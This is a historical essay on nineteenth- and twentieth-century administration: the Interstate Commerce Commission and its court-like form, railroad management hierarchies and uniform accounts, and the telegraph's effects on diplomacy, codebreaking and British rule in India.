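There is still a good argument for treating 1887 as a turning point, because the railroad commission created that year was influential even though it was not the first regulatory agency. Its planners started from the state commissions. Critics in Congress objected that, under the common law, only courts could decide disputes about private rights, so the commission's supporters redesigned it to resemble a court. Presidents appointed lawyers to it. Its first chairman, Thomas Cooley, was a former state judge and a leading authority on constitutional law, and the commission heard cases much as a court would. Judges reviewed its decisions, which gave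 it another reason to follow court procedures. By the early twentieth century it had become the model for other agencies, and formal hearings had become normal in American administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, also had five members, limits on how many could come from one party, and the same three grounds for removal. Congress later used the same form for radio licensing.

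The two arguments are compatible, because Mashaw shows that the functions of a regulatory agency existed before 1887, while the argument for 1887 is about the procedures that later agencies copied. Neither argument implies that the railroad was the main cause of those procedures. The procedures resembled a court's because lawyers objected to officials judging private disputes, and those objections would have applied equally to a canal commission.

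### Whom the commission served

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The historian Gabriel Kolko made the best-known case for capture in railroad regulation in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965). He argued that many railroad managers wanted federal regulation because their private agreements to keep rates up kept collapsing and because they preferred one federal regulator to many hostile states. On this view, the commission was useful to the railroads from the start because it could enforce prices that the companies could not enforce on one another.

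The statute only partly fits this theory. A law written for a railroad cartel would hardly have prohibited pooling, the cartel's main instrument, and the companies would have had less reason to fight the commission in court throughout the 1890s. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) explain the statute as a legislative bargain, rejecting both the pure capture theory and the view that Congress acted simply to correct railroad abuses. Congressional committees could veto proposals, and a bill needed a majority in two chambers where the affected interests had different strengths. The resulting law benefited some railroads and some of their customers, notably short-distance shippers.

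The bargain explains the statute better than it explains the commission's later history, since an agency created for mixed purposes can still come to depend on one group. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had come to rely on the railroads for political support and favoured them over newer competitors, such as truck companies. Detecting this kind of capture requires looking at whose requests the agency grants and who defends it when Congress threatens its budget. Comparing the statutes of 1887 and 1906 would not reveal it, because a captured agency can keep all its legal powers.

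### Britain's railway inspectors

Britain had public steam railways before the United States. The Railway Regulation Act of 1840 allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to appoint railway inspectors, and required companies to give notice before opening a passenger line and to report accidents that caused injuries. An Act of 1842 let the Board postpone the opening of an unsafe line. The early inspectors, who were officers of the Royal Engineers, also investigated accidents and published their findings, but for decades they could rarely force a company to follow their advice on a line already in use. Parliament made the main safety systems compulsory for passenger railways only in 1889, after a runaway excursion train at Armagh in Ireland killed about eighty people.

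The British inspectors were more like the American steamboat inspectors than the railroad commissioners. They were technical experts who dealt with safety, but they worked under a minister and had no board of their own. Parliament created a separate body of railway commissioners in 1846 but abolished it in 1851 and returned its work to the Board of Trade. In 1873 Parliament created another, this time mainly to settle disputes over the treatment of traffic, and in 1888 replaced it with a body that was formally a court.

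Britain and the United States both set up expert safety inspection after steam accidents, and both created court-like bodies for disputes between railways and their customers. These similarities are only modest evidence that the technology pushed both countries in the same direction, because they shared a legal tradition and Americans knew about British practice. But Britain left safety to a department under a minister, while Congress spread authority among commissioners from both parties. A country could thus run and inspect a large railway network without an American-style independent regulatory commission, a multi-member agency that makes rules and judges cases in one field and whose members the president cannot dismiss at will.

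### The end of the commission and of the protection from dismissal

By the 1970s, trucks, cars and aircraft had taken much of the railroads' traffic, several large railroads had gone bankrupt, and economists of both parties partly blamed rate regulation. Congress deregulated most railroad and trucking rates in 1980. At the end of 1995 it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave the remaining duties to a smaller body, the Surface Transportation Board. Newer technology contributed to these changes, because a railroad that competes with trucks has less power over its customers. But freight trains still ran on privately owned tracks after the commission was abolished, which suggests that railroads themselves had never required it.

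The form that other agencies had copied lasted longer. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld FTC members' protection from dismissal after President Franklin Roosevelt removed a commissioner over policy. The Court reasoned that the agency's work was mainly legislative and judicial in character, and so outside the president's executive power. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that courts at first applied the precedent broadly to boards with several members.

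That protection is now largely gone. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection violated the separation of powers. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the principle that the president need not control an agency with no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, enforces them against private parties and collects billions of dollars in penalties. Most regulatory commissions do at least some of this, so the reasoning probably applies to many of them, including the Surface Transportation Board, whose members have the same statutory protection.

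The Court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. In a separate case, it voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, found the language of the Slaughter opinion exceptionally broad and thought it might even weaken the protections of ordinary civil servants, according to the ABA Journal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter, called the decision "grievously wrong".

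This change altered who ultimately controls the agencies, though no new machine was involved. It also returned the FTC's members to roughly the legal position of the steamboat inspectors of 1852, whom the president could presumably dismiss at will. The Court's official summary says the same of the early multi-member agencies that Slaughter had cited as precedents. The steamboat board still acted quite independently. In 1860, after complaints of lax enforcement, the Secretary of the Treasury asked it to redraw its districts. The board replied that the complaints were unfounded and that Congress should appoint a tenth inspector instead. Its members could give that answer because the president did not use his power to replace them, although no statute prevented him from doing so.

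## Railroad companies and management by salaried hierarchy

When the five members of the Interstate Commerce Commission began work in 1887, the largest railroads they regulated had spent more than thirty years building layers of salaried managers, who collected daily reports on trains, freight and repairs. The companies therefore knew far more about their business than the commission did.

The owner of an early workshop could manage it by walking around and seeing who was idle and which machine had stopped, and a broken loom did not endanger the loom beside it. A railroad's managers could see almost none of its work. Most early American lines ran trains in both directions on a single track, and the timetable that kept them apart was little help when one ran late. Before the telegraph, a conductor waiting on a siding could not find out where the other train was. Two conductors could each make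 a sensible guess and still meet head-on, so the company needed one rule for how long to wait and managers to make sure every crew followed it.

The best-known account of the modern company starts from this problem. The business historian Alfred Chandler (1965), in *The Railroads*, argued that railroads had to devise new ways to run scattered equipment and supervise thousands of specialised workers, and that their solutions became the basic plan of the American corporation.

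### The Western collision and the Erie plan

The Western Railroad ran about 156 miles from Worcester, Massachusetts, to the Hudson River opposite Albany, New York. The first train covered the full route on 4 October 1841, according to *Western RR* (Twain's Geography). The next day two passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring seventeen others. Before the end of the year the company's chief engineer, George Whistler, set out a new organisation in a "Report on Avoiding Collisions and Governing the Employees". Each division of the line had its own managers for trains, track and engines, who reported to a central office. Chandler considered this the first modern internal structure in an American business.

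Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, explained the reasoning in his report for 1855. The Erie ran about 450 miles from the Hudson to Lake Erie, and long railroads like it cost more to run per mile than short ones. McCallum compared a 50-mile road with a 500-mile one. On the short road, the superintendent could be out on the line constantly, each employee was "personally known to him", and questions reached him at once. Even a poor system might work there, he argued, but it would fail on the long road.

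Some invented figures show how quickly the work grows with the length of the road. Suppose trains average 25 miles an hour and leave each end of a single track every four hours, day and night. On the 50-mile road, a trip takes two hours and each train meets one other, so there are six meetings a day. On the 500-mile road, a trip takes twenty hours and each train meets ten others, for sixty meetings a day. One late train can delay the ten it was due to meet, and each of those can delay more. If the superintendent sets out to deal with a problem at the far end, five more trains will have left each terminus before he arrives.

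McCallum split the long road into six geographical divisions, each small enough for one person to manage, and gave each a superintendent with the authority to run it. Employees took orders only from their immediate superior. Telegraph operators reported the position of trains every hour, with the reasons for any delay, and clerks entered the reports in a table that showed the whole line at a glance. Conductors, station agents and engineers also filed daily reports. A conductor and a station agent often reported on the same train, so the head office could check one report against the other. *The Chandlerian Panopticon*, a conference paper on railroad labour, stresses that such systems also monitored the managers who supervised the workers.

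McCallum and Henshaw's 1855 chart, *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*, gave the number and class of employees in each department. It is one of the earliest organisation charts of any company. Locomotive drivers struck against McCallum's rules in 1854 and again in 1856, and he left the company in 1857. But by the end of the 1870s, most American railroads had adopted the divisional structure.

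Steamboat companies had little need for anything similar. The largest line on the western rivers had six boats, and according to Chandler, its total costs rarely exceeded $175,000 a year. The Western Railroad's payroll alone was that large in 1850. Four years later, a single department of the Pennsylvania Railroad paid more than a million dollars in wages.

### Chandler's explanation

In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler defined the modern business enterprise as one with many distinct operating units, coordinated by a hierarchy of salaried managers. A railroad division counts as a distinct unit because it could in principle be a separate company that bargained with its neighbours over each shipment. The railroad's managers fit the definition because they make a career of running the business, whether or not they own any of it.

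*Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization*, a teaching summary, addresses why hierarchies of managers came to run large companies. When goods moved by wind, water and animals, an owner with one or two managers could supervise a day's output. Railways, the telegraph and cheap coal increased the speed and volume of business until bargaining between many small firms became cumbersome. A hierarchy could then schedule the flow of goods more cheaply than a market could, and companies that built one came to dominate their industries. Railroads were the first to reach this point, when they had more track than one superintendent could manage.

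The theory explains Britain less easily. Britain had railways first, but its industrial firms were slower to build large hierarchies, and families kept control of policy for longer. The summary attributes this partly to Britain's many specialised suppliers, which gave a manufacturer less reason to take over each stage of production. Railways alone evidently did not produce the same kind of company everywhere. By the end of the twentieth century, smaller and more specialised firms were outperforming many of the large hierarchical ones. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*, by Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin, proposed a wider history to replace Chandler's.

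### The Army's earlier hierarchy

The United States Army met most of Chandler's definition before any American railroad had opened. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) makes this case using archival work by the historian Charles O'Connell. John C. Calhoun, Secretary of War from 1817 to 1825, ran the Army through specialised bureaus for supply, engineering, pay and other functions. The bureau chiefs worked in Washington and reported to him, while generals commanded two geographical divisions. From 1821, a printed manual prescribed the forms officers had to fill in every month, quarter and year.

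This structure produced a dispute over whether a specialist in the field answered to the local commander or to his own department. In 1817 General Andrew Jackson threatened to resign because Washington had recalled an engineer from his division without telling him. Calhoun let the bureaus keep their authority over specialists but required them to send orders through the regional commanders. Decades later, the railroads had a similar dispute and reached a similar compromise.

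O'Connell found direct evidence that the similarity came from copying. In 1827 the Army lent three brigades of engineers to the new Baltimore and Ohio Railroad to survey its route. One of their officers, Captain William McNeill, drafted rules for the company's engineering department and later said that he had modelled them on the Army's, sometimes word for word. The rules, which the board adopted in 1828, required staff to use the Army's forms until the company had others. McNeill, Whistler and a third Army engineer later wrote the Western's rule book of 1840.

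Hoskin and Macve (2000), in *Knowing More as Knowing Less*, trace the new management more to the Army's school than to its chain of command. Whistler had studied at the Military Academy at West Point, as had Herman Haupt, who reorganised the Pennsylvania Railroad. The academy's superintendent, Sylvanus Thayer, made cadets write constantly and had instructors examine and grade the results. Hoskin and Macve argue that graduates later treated employees in the same way. Their best evidence comes from the federal armoury in Springfield, Massachusetts, where another graduate, Daniel Tyler, timed each task in making a musket in 1832. The armoury began to manage its workers by his method in 1841. A factory on one site has no single track or distant staff to manage, so those problems cannot explain why the armoury adopted the method.

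Hoskin and Macve also challenge the usual story of the Western, finding that Whistler's organisation was in force from the railroad's first day of operation in 1839, two years before the collision. Catskill Archive's *History of the Railways* dates the opening to Springfield to 1 October of that year, when the line was only about 54 miles long, almost exactly the length McCallum thought one superintendent could manage. If Hoskin and Macve's date is right, the Western had a formal hierarchy before distance made one necessary, and the accident at most led the company to tighten it.

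The Army evidence contradicts Chandler's claim that railroad managers worked out their structures without borrowing. It does less to undermine his claim that railroads gave business a reason to have such structures. The Army also had to control people across long distances, which fits the idea that organisations build hierarchies when work spreads beyond one person's sight. The evidence of copying is also uneven. For McCallum, *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* relies on the similarity between his principles and Calhoun's, and it concedes that McCallum had no obvious military experience. Two administrators facing the same problem may well reach similar answers independently.

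The railroads also made reporting faster. Quarterly returns help to catch a dishonest quartermaster, but keeping trains apart requires much more frequent reports. Hourly reporting is therefore the part of the Erie plan that the railroad most plausibly caused. A narrower version of Chandler's causal claim still holds: railroads gave private companies a strong reason to adopt a method that a public body had already developed, and to run it much faster. Even this may overstate how much the companies needed the method, since Hoskin and Macve note that the early systems were more elaborate than survival required.

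### Uniform accounts

The railroads' reports and ledgers helped them resist regulation. Suppose a railroad with $5 million invested earns $1 million in a year and spends $700,000 to run its trains. Its profit is $300,000, or 6 per cent of its investment. If it also replaces a wooden bridge with a steel one for $100,000 and counts the whole cost as a running expense, its profit falls to 4 per cent, and it can tell the regulator that it needs higher rates. Another company might count a similar bridge as an investment. A commissioner comparing their reports cannot tell which company is more profitable until both use the same rule.

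Henry Carter Adams, an economist, was the commission's statistician from 1887 to 1911 and spent much of that time trying to establish such a rule. At first the commission could ask for annual reports but had no effective way to make companies keep their books alike. The Hepburn Act of 1906 made the prescribed accounts compulsory, prohibited railroads from keeping any others, and let federal examiners inspect the books. Some states acted too, and in December 1907 the New York Public Service Commission, Second District (1907), decided to establish uniform accounts for the railroads under its authority.

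Compulsory accounts transformed the commission by changing both its legal powers and what it could know. The commission governed through these accounts, using them mainly to detect what the railroads were doing. *From Rate Regulation to Financial Control*, a conference paper, says one implicit goal was to reduce the railroads' advantage in information.

The commission still relied on the industry to design the system. In the early 1900s the railroads' accounting officers had an association with nearly 500 members, and one of its committees worked closely with Adams's office. *The Accounting System Prescribed for Railroads By the Interstate Commerce Commission* judged that he and the commission had "originated nothing of importance" in it and had only elaborated what the companies already did. The commission therefore saw the business largely through categories that railroad managers had devised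 for themselves. The railroads did not necessarily control the result, since a regulator can use companies' accounting methods for its own purposes.

Better accounts could not settle every question either. Freight and passenger trains use the same track, so accounts cannot show how much of the cost of a new rail is due to each. The commission gave up an early attempt to divide such costs. In *The Mind's Eye of Reform*, Miranti (1989) found that the difficulty of producing accurate and relevant statistics often undermined the commission's regulatory goals. In the 1920s the commission used rate-of-return figures to discourage speculation and guide mergers, but this system proved ineffective in the Depression and ended.

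### Company methods in public offices

Railroad methods reached government through people as well as statutes. The Union government put McCallum in charge of the railroads it needed to fight the Civil War, which brought a style of management that owed much to the Army back to the War Department. In 1893 a congressional commission under Representative Alexander Dockery hired three experts with railroad accounting experience to study how federal departments worked. An Act of 1894 then reorganised the Treasury's auditing. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt put Charles Hallam Keep, a Treasury official, in charge of another review of office methods. Two years later Keep was one of the New York commissioners who prescribed accounts for railroads.

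Covaleski, Dirsmith and Samuel (1995), in *The Impact of John R. Commons*, place such efforts within a wider movement to replace political bargaining with measurement, prediction and business technique. They argue that this movement changed how officials made decisions and also took decisions away from local government. Railroads supplied some of its methods and experts, but other reforms had separate causes. For example, Congress introduced competitive examinations for many federal jobs in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker had killed President James Garfield.

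### Beniger's control revolution

The sociologist James Beniger argued in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that steam power moved goods and people faster than existing organisations could track them, which produced a "crisis of control" in the nineteenth century. In his account, businesses and governments responded with bureaucracy, telegraphs, standard forms and eventually computers. In the extracts reproduced in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, control means comparing what is happening with a goal and communicating the correction. McCallum's head office did this when it compared hourly reports with the timetable. Beniger also described rationalisation as discarding information so that an organisation can process the rest. Uniform accounts fit this description well because they ignore most of what makes one bridge different from another.

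The chronology supports Beniger only in part. The hourly reports on the Erie did follow a problem of speed and distance. But Beniger held that bureaucracy began to approach its modern form only in the late Industrial Revolution. Calhoun's War Department had specialised bureaus, career officers and printed forms by the early 1820s, before the United States had railroads or a telegraph. Its need for control came from territorial expansion and the failures of the War of 1812 rather than from steam power.

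Beniger also claimed that a society's ability to maintain control is directly proportional to the development of its information technologies. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a counterexample. In the 1890s it had access to the same typewriters and telegraph as the railroads, but it could not make them keep comparable books. Its control improved after 1906 because Congress had given it the right to prescribe and inspect their accounts.

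## Telegraph and radio in diplomacy and administration

By the mid-1850s, the head office of the Erie Railroad could learn by telegraph within the hour that a train was late. Ten years later, a foreign secretary in London who wanted to restrain his envoy in Japan still had to send a letter that took two months or more to arrive. Over the following decades, governments ran lines and cables to their embassies and colonies and could begin to direct officials they had previously had to trust. Radio later let governments direct ships at sea as well, and speak to the people of another country without that country's permission.

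### When the capital can decide

Suppose an envoy faces a question that someone has to settle within *d* days. A message home takes *m* days, ministers need *c* days to consider it, and the answer takes another *m* days. The capital can decide only if

2*m* + *c* ≤ *d*

An envoy who cannot get an answer from his ministers in time has to decide for himself. They can give him general instructions before he leaves, but they have to write them without knowing what question will come up.

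*A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a study of communications in British India, gives enough dated message times to apply this rule to London and Bombay. The table assumes that ministers answer immediately.

| Link between London and Bombay | One way | Message and answer | Can London decide within three months? | Within a month? | Within a week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship round Africa, before the 1830s | 4–6 months | A year or more | No | No | No |
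| Steamer and overland post, 1830 | 59 days | About 4 months | No | No | No |
| Regular steamers, 1858 | 4–6 weeks | 8–12 weeks at best | Barely | No | No |
| Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire, 1865 | 6 days 9 hours | About 13 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| British cable, 1870 | 6 hours | 12 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accounts of the telegraph usually understate how much steamships had already sped up communication between Britain and India. *Telekommunikation in Britisch-Indien (ca. 1850–1930)* (Mann, 2009) reports that the journey between Calcutta and London fell from 145 days to 39 between 1820 and 1860. Steamships therefore saved 106 days each way before any long ocean cable worked reliably, and the cable could save at most 39 more. Steamships were already fast enough for London to decide questions that could wait three months, including many about appointments and taxes. The cable mattered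 most for questions that could wait only days or weeks, such as whether to use force.

*The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) describes two British ministers in Japan who faced such questions, with different outcomes. One of them, Sir Rutherford Alcock, had instructions to protect British trade and avoid a war. When a hostile clan closed the Shimonoseki Straits to foreign ships, he organised a multinational naval force, which destroyed the clan's gun batteries in September 1864. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, had heard of the plan in August and had written to recall him and warn against using force, but his letters were still on their way when the ships attacked. Russell read Alcock's report of the victory on 27 November and wrote back to approve, but Alcock had already sailed for home, believing he was in disgrace.

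By July 1875 a telegraph line had reached Japan. Alcock's successor, Sir Harry Parkes, had become convinced that Russia and Japan were about to attack Korea, and he wanted the navy to seize Port Hamilton, an island harbour off the Korean coast, within the week. He wired London for approval. The Foreign Office wired its embassies in Berlin and St Petersburg, found that neither had heard anything to support the story, and ordered Parkes to abandon the plan. The telegraph had changed how Britain detected threats as well as how it decided what to do about them, because London could now compare reports from several capitals before making a decision. Nicholls thinks Parkes would very likely have gone ahead without a telegraph, given his part in starting the Second Opium War, though nobody can know. Britain was still willing to take the harbour, and the navy occupied it in 1885 on orders from London.

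The rule identifies when a capital can make a decision, but a capital able to decide may still leave the matter to its envoy. Ernest Satow, Britain's minister in Tokyo from 1895 to 1900, asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, for instructions and received very few. Japan was a minor concern in London, and a telegram still cost 7.70 francs a word in 1897. The cabinet took over policy towards Japan only between 1900 and 1902, when it negotiated an alliance with the Japanese, about thirty years after the telegraph had made such control possible. Russia's expansion in Asia explains the change better than any improvement in the cables.

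Salisbury even used the telegraph as an argument against the alliance. A treaty that commits a country in advance is useful when there will be no time to consult. He thought a crisis was unlikely to come too suddenly for governments to consult by telegraph, so he saw no reason to let another power decide whether Britain would go to war.

### Fast news, slow news and war

The standard history of the subject, Nickles (2003), *Under the Wire*, compares a crisis from before the telegraph with two later ones. The early crisis is the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. One American grievance was the Orders in Council, the rules under which the Royal Navy stopped American ships from trading with French ports. On 16 June 1812 the British government agreed to suspend them. President James Madison signed the declaration of war two days later. News of the concession reached Washington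 only in August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The United States Declares War on Britain in 1812*. Indiana University Libraries' *First steps* dates the arrival in Britain of news of the war to the end of July, so for about six weeks both governments were acting on outdated information.

Madison later speculated that Congress would have held back if it had known of Britain's concession on the Orders. The Senate had voted for war by only 19 to 13, so he may have been right. But *War of 1812*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Madison's message to Congress had put another grievance first, impressment, the British practice of forcing sailors from American ships into the Royal Navy. Britain had not given that up. When news of the concession arrived, the commanders on the Canadian border agreed to a truce, but Madison rejected it and the war went on for more than two years. A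 cable would probably have delayed the war but might not have prevented it.

In the Trent affair, slow communication may have helped keep the peace. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a United States warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. The Journal of the Civil War Era's *Lessons in Diplomacy* (2017) calls this the most dangerous foreign policy dilemma the Lincoln administration faced. An Atlantic cable had failed in 1858 after a few weeks of use, so the news travelled by ship and reached London on 27 November. The British demand for the envoys' release reached Washington on 18 December, and the American government agreed to it on 26 December.

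Without a working cable, American celebrations of the capture had time to fade before the public confronted an angry British cabinet, hence the common claim that a cable would have brought war. But the delay also held up a message that might have calmed the British. On 30 November the American secretary of state, William Seward, wrote that the warship's captain had acted without orders. The American minister in London could not tell Russell this until 19 December, by which time Britain was shipping troops to Canada. A cable would have carried Seward's disclaimer as fast as the news of the capture. The delayed news was a concession in 1812 but mainly a provocation in 1861, so neither case supports a general law about the speed of communication.

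Nickles did find a general change in the conditions under which ministers worked. According to Steury's (2004) review of *Under the Wire*, public opinion had usually formed after a crisis was over, but with the telegraph it formed while ministers were still deciding, and people missed the weeks in which tempers had once had time to cool. Officials had complained of haste from early on. Edmund Hammond, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office from 1854 to 1873, said that the telegraph tempted officials to "answer off-hand points which had much better be considered", according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*.

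The crisis of July 1914 is the most famous test of this complaint. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Steury concludes that speed "certainly was not the issue" and, following Nickles, emphasizes the hesitation of the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. This conclusion is convincing for the first three and a half weeks, when events moved slowly enough for a courier on horseback to keep up.

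It is less convincing for the days that followed. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. Germany then gave Russia twelve hours to halt its mobilisation and Belgium twelve hours to let the German army through. The historian Stephen Kern argued in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that the rush of telegrams and telephone calls overwhelmed the diplomats. The armies' railway timetables account for much of the hurry, because each general staff feared that its enemy would assemble first. But a government can demand an answer from a distant capital in twelve hours only if a telegram can get there and back within that time. Governments often set the deadline *d* themselves, though the rule above treats it as fixed, and they can shorten it as messages get faster. Britain had allowed the Americans seven days in the Trent affair, and ballistic missiles would later leave a president only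 minutes to respond to an attack.

Some people had expected the telegraph to make war pointless, including Norman Angell, who wrote in 1911 of a future in which "the telegraph and the bank have rendered military force economically futile" (quoted in Müller and Tworek, *'The telegraph and the bank'*). He may well have been right that a war between industrial states would not pay, but governments still went to war in 1914.

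### Clerks, codes and eavesdroppers

The telegraph also changed the daily work of foreign ministries. The Foreign Office in London hired resident clerks in 1859 to handle telegrams that arrived after hours, and the State Department in Washington opened a telegraph office in 1866. Staff had to encode every confidential message before sending it and decode it on arrival. According to Steury, this helped turn diplomacy from a career that left time for other pursuits into more than a full-time job.

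The State Department's first coded message over the new Atlantic cable shows how badly prepared some ministries were. In November 1866, Secretary of State Seward learned that Napoleon III had delayed the withdrawal of French troops from Mexico. The news came in a letter from John Bigelow, the American minister in Paris, that had taken two weeks to cross the Atlantic. *Seward's Other Folly*, a history by the US National Security Agency, describes Seward's reply, a protest sent the next day that ran to 3,722 words in a code dating from 1803. Seward estimated that the code multiplied the number of words by about five. The cable company charged double for coded messages, so secrecy raised the cost about tenfold. The bill came to $19,540.50, and the dispute over it ended in a lawsuit.

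The code also did little to keep the message secret. Bigelow had warned months earlier that the French interior ministry saw everything that passed over French wires, and that European governments probably had the key to the code. Seward replied that people believed the code to be the "most inscrutable ever invented". The *New York Herald* then printed the whole protest, and the next steamer to reach France brought a copy. Anyone who had kept the coded version could compare the two and recover much of the code. Bigelow concluded that Seward had written the message for Congress and not for the emperor.

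The high price of telegrams could also bring back the delays of the age of sail. On 13 July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest had warnings of war to report, but his superiors had told him to economise, so he sent a letter instead of a telegram. It arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

A telegraph office did not by itself produce a modern ministry. Within a few years of the Atlantic cable's completion, Congress cut the State Department's staff from 48 to 31, according to the department's *The Death and Resurrection of FRUS, 1868–1876*. A description quoted in the department's *A Short History of the Department of State* calls it "an antiquated feeble organization" in 1898, when it had been using the cable for thirty-two years. Britain had a world empire to run and more reason to pay for clerks, so in 1889 Salisbury could say of the Foreign Office,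 "we positively exist by virtue of the telegraph".

Interception probably transformed governments more than speed did. A spy who wanted to read a sealed letter had to get hold of it secretly, but companies and foreign post offices handled telegrams in transit. Steury notes that all governments routinely collected copies of the telegrams sent from their territory. He comes close to calling the telegraph the seminal event in the creation of the modern intelligence service.

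The Zimmermann telegram is the best-known result. The Royal Navy had cut Germany's undersea cables at the start of the First World War. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, wanted to offer Mexico the return of territory it had lost to the United States if it joined the war on Germany's side. He sent the offer to his envoy in Mexico through the German embassy in Washington, using American diplomatic channels that the State Department had opened to Germany on the understanding that its messages concerned peace. American messages from Europe crossed cables that Britain controlled, and naval codebreakers in London read them. Their chief, Admiral Reginald Hall, passed the text to Washington in a way that hid how he had got it. Newspapers published it on 1 March, and the United States declared war five weeks later. The submarine campaign that Germany had begun in February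 might have brought the United States into the war anyway, but the telegram had an immediate effect on American opinion. Nickles adds that the text reached the German embassy so garbled that its staff struggled to decipher it, and Hall probably had the better copy.

Germany was vulnerable here because its foreign ministry could no longer reach its own envoys without using its enemy's network. It is less clear that the telegraph gave rise to government codebreaking. European governments had long opened and deciphered diplomatic mail, and Vienna was famous for it in the eighteenth century. Britain closed its deciphering office in 1844, just as telegraphy was spreading, and did not set up another in London until 1914. The cables made a large codebreaking office worthwhile, but Britain created one only because of the war.

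Historians still disagree about how much freedom envoys lost. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, complained of the "telegraphic demoralisation of those who formerly had to act for themselves". Many examples support him. In March 1891, the day after a mob in New Orleans lynched eleven men of Italian origin, Secretary of State James Blaine sent the American minister in Rome a seven-word instruction: "Deliver accompanying telegram to foreign office promptly." Blaine's telegram, printed in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, left the minister nothing to decide. Eighty years earlier, the American minister in London, William Pinkney, had demanded the repeal of the Orders in Council "on his own responsibility", as the historian Henry Adams put it in *History of the United States of America, Volume 6 (of 9)*.

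Nickles is more careful than Rumbold. Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire* (2003) says he concludes that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy, but Nicholls takes Nickles to hold that it devastated the autonomy of the man on the spot. Steury thinks that many of the new limits were more annoying than real, because a government would think twice before ignoring a senior ambassador in an important post. These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the envoy's power to make decisions from his role as an adviser. He lost much of his power to commit his country in a crisis, but he often kept his influence over what ministers believed about the country where he served. Some ministers valued envoys because consulting them slowed decisions down.

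This was a transformation by the test used for the earlier cases. Envoys' formal powers barely changed, because they had always been legally bound to follow instructions. But ministers in the capital could now make decisions that envoys used to make, and could learn of a crisis while it was still happening.

### Cables and colonial government in India

In 1852 the governor-general of India, the Marquess of Dalhousie, complained to London that everything in the world was moving faster except Indian business. He began building telegraph lines the next year. In 1854 he told a friend that messages between Calcutta and Bombay had taken less than a day instead of a month.

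Only the trunk lines of India's telegraph were ready when Indian soldiers rebelled in May 1857. The British used them to warn garrisons and move troops, and one official later said the telegraph had "saved India". Headrick calls the telegraph indispensable to the British, but also says the rebellion failed largely because it never spread beyond the north. News of the rebellion took forty days to reach London. The telegraph therefore first strengthened the Calcutta government's control over its own officers, while communication with London remained nearly as slow as before.

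The rebellion also led Parliament to abolish the East India Company's rule in 1858 and put a minister in London in charge of India. The most important legal step towards central control came twelve years before the cable that would have made daily control practical. The British government was eager for a cable and, during the rebellion, signed a fifty-year contract for one through the Red Sea, but the crew laid it too tightly over the rocks and it broke before carrying any messages. The land line of 1865 crossed so many borders that operators who knew little English often garbled the telegrams, and British officials disliked sending secrets through foreign hands. The cable of 1870 solved both problems because it ran entirely under British control.

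Even then, London's control did not increase everywhere. In an earlier book, *The Invisible Weapon*, Headrick argued that telegraphy did not greatly increase control on the fringes of the empire, because it was expensive, messages arrived garbled and many officials remained stubbornly independent. Mann cites research on Ceylon which found that the telegraph was only one more way to communicate and did not tighten control within the colony or from London.

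The government also could not keep the network to itself. Persian and Roman rulers had reserved their courier roads for official business, but even Britain could not afford cables and mail steamers without paying customers, so these were open to the public from the start. Traders, news agencies and Indian politicians all used them. When the viceroy decided to partition Bengal, a boycott of British goods began in Calcutta and spread across India through newspapers and telegrams. The government had helped it spread by cutting the rate for press telegrams. In 1908 striking telegraph workers used the telegraph to extend their strike across India and Burma.

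Officials responded with press laws, and by 1919 they had fined 350 presses and 300 newspapers. But there were far too many publications to read, and most of the available censors were English-speaking Indians who sympathised with the nationalists. Mohandas Gandhi and Jawaharlal Nehru later ran a national movement by rail, post and telegraph. During the Quit India campaign of the Second World War, Congress leaders called on supporters to cut the wires, since by then the government needed the network more than the movement did.

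Headrick concludes that the communications network Britain had built to make its rule permanent undermined that rule instead. He makes a good case that an independence movement as large as India's needed the network, but British rule might have ended without it. Colonies with far thinner networks, including much of French and British Africa, also became independent within about fifteen years of India, so the telegraph probably affected how Indians organised more than whether the empire would end.

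### The telegraph union

At first, telegraph lines stopped at national borders. At Strasbourg, a French clerk wrote out each incoming message and passed it across a table to a colleague from the German state of Baden, who sent it on. Neighbouring states signed agreements to connect their lines, but a message across several countries could still fall under several sets of rules and prices. In 1865 twenty states, nearly all of them European, met in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union. They agreed to use Morse code on international lines and to simplify their charges. They also promised to protect the secrecy of messages, though each state kept the right to stop any telegram it considered dangerous. In 1868 a conference in Vienna added a permanent office in Bern.

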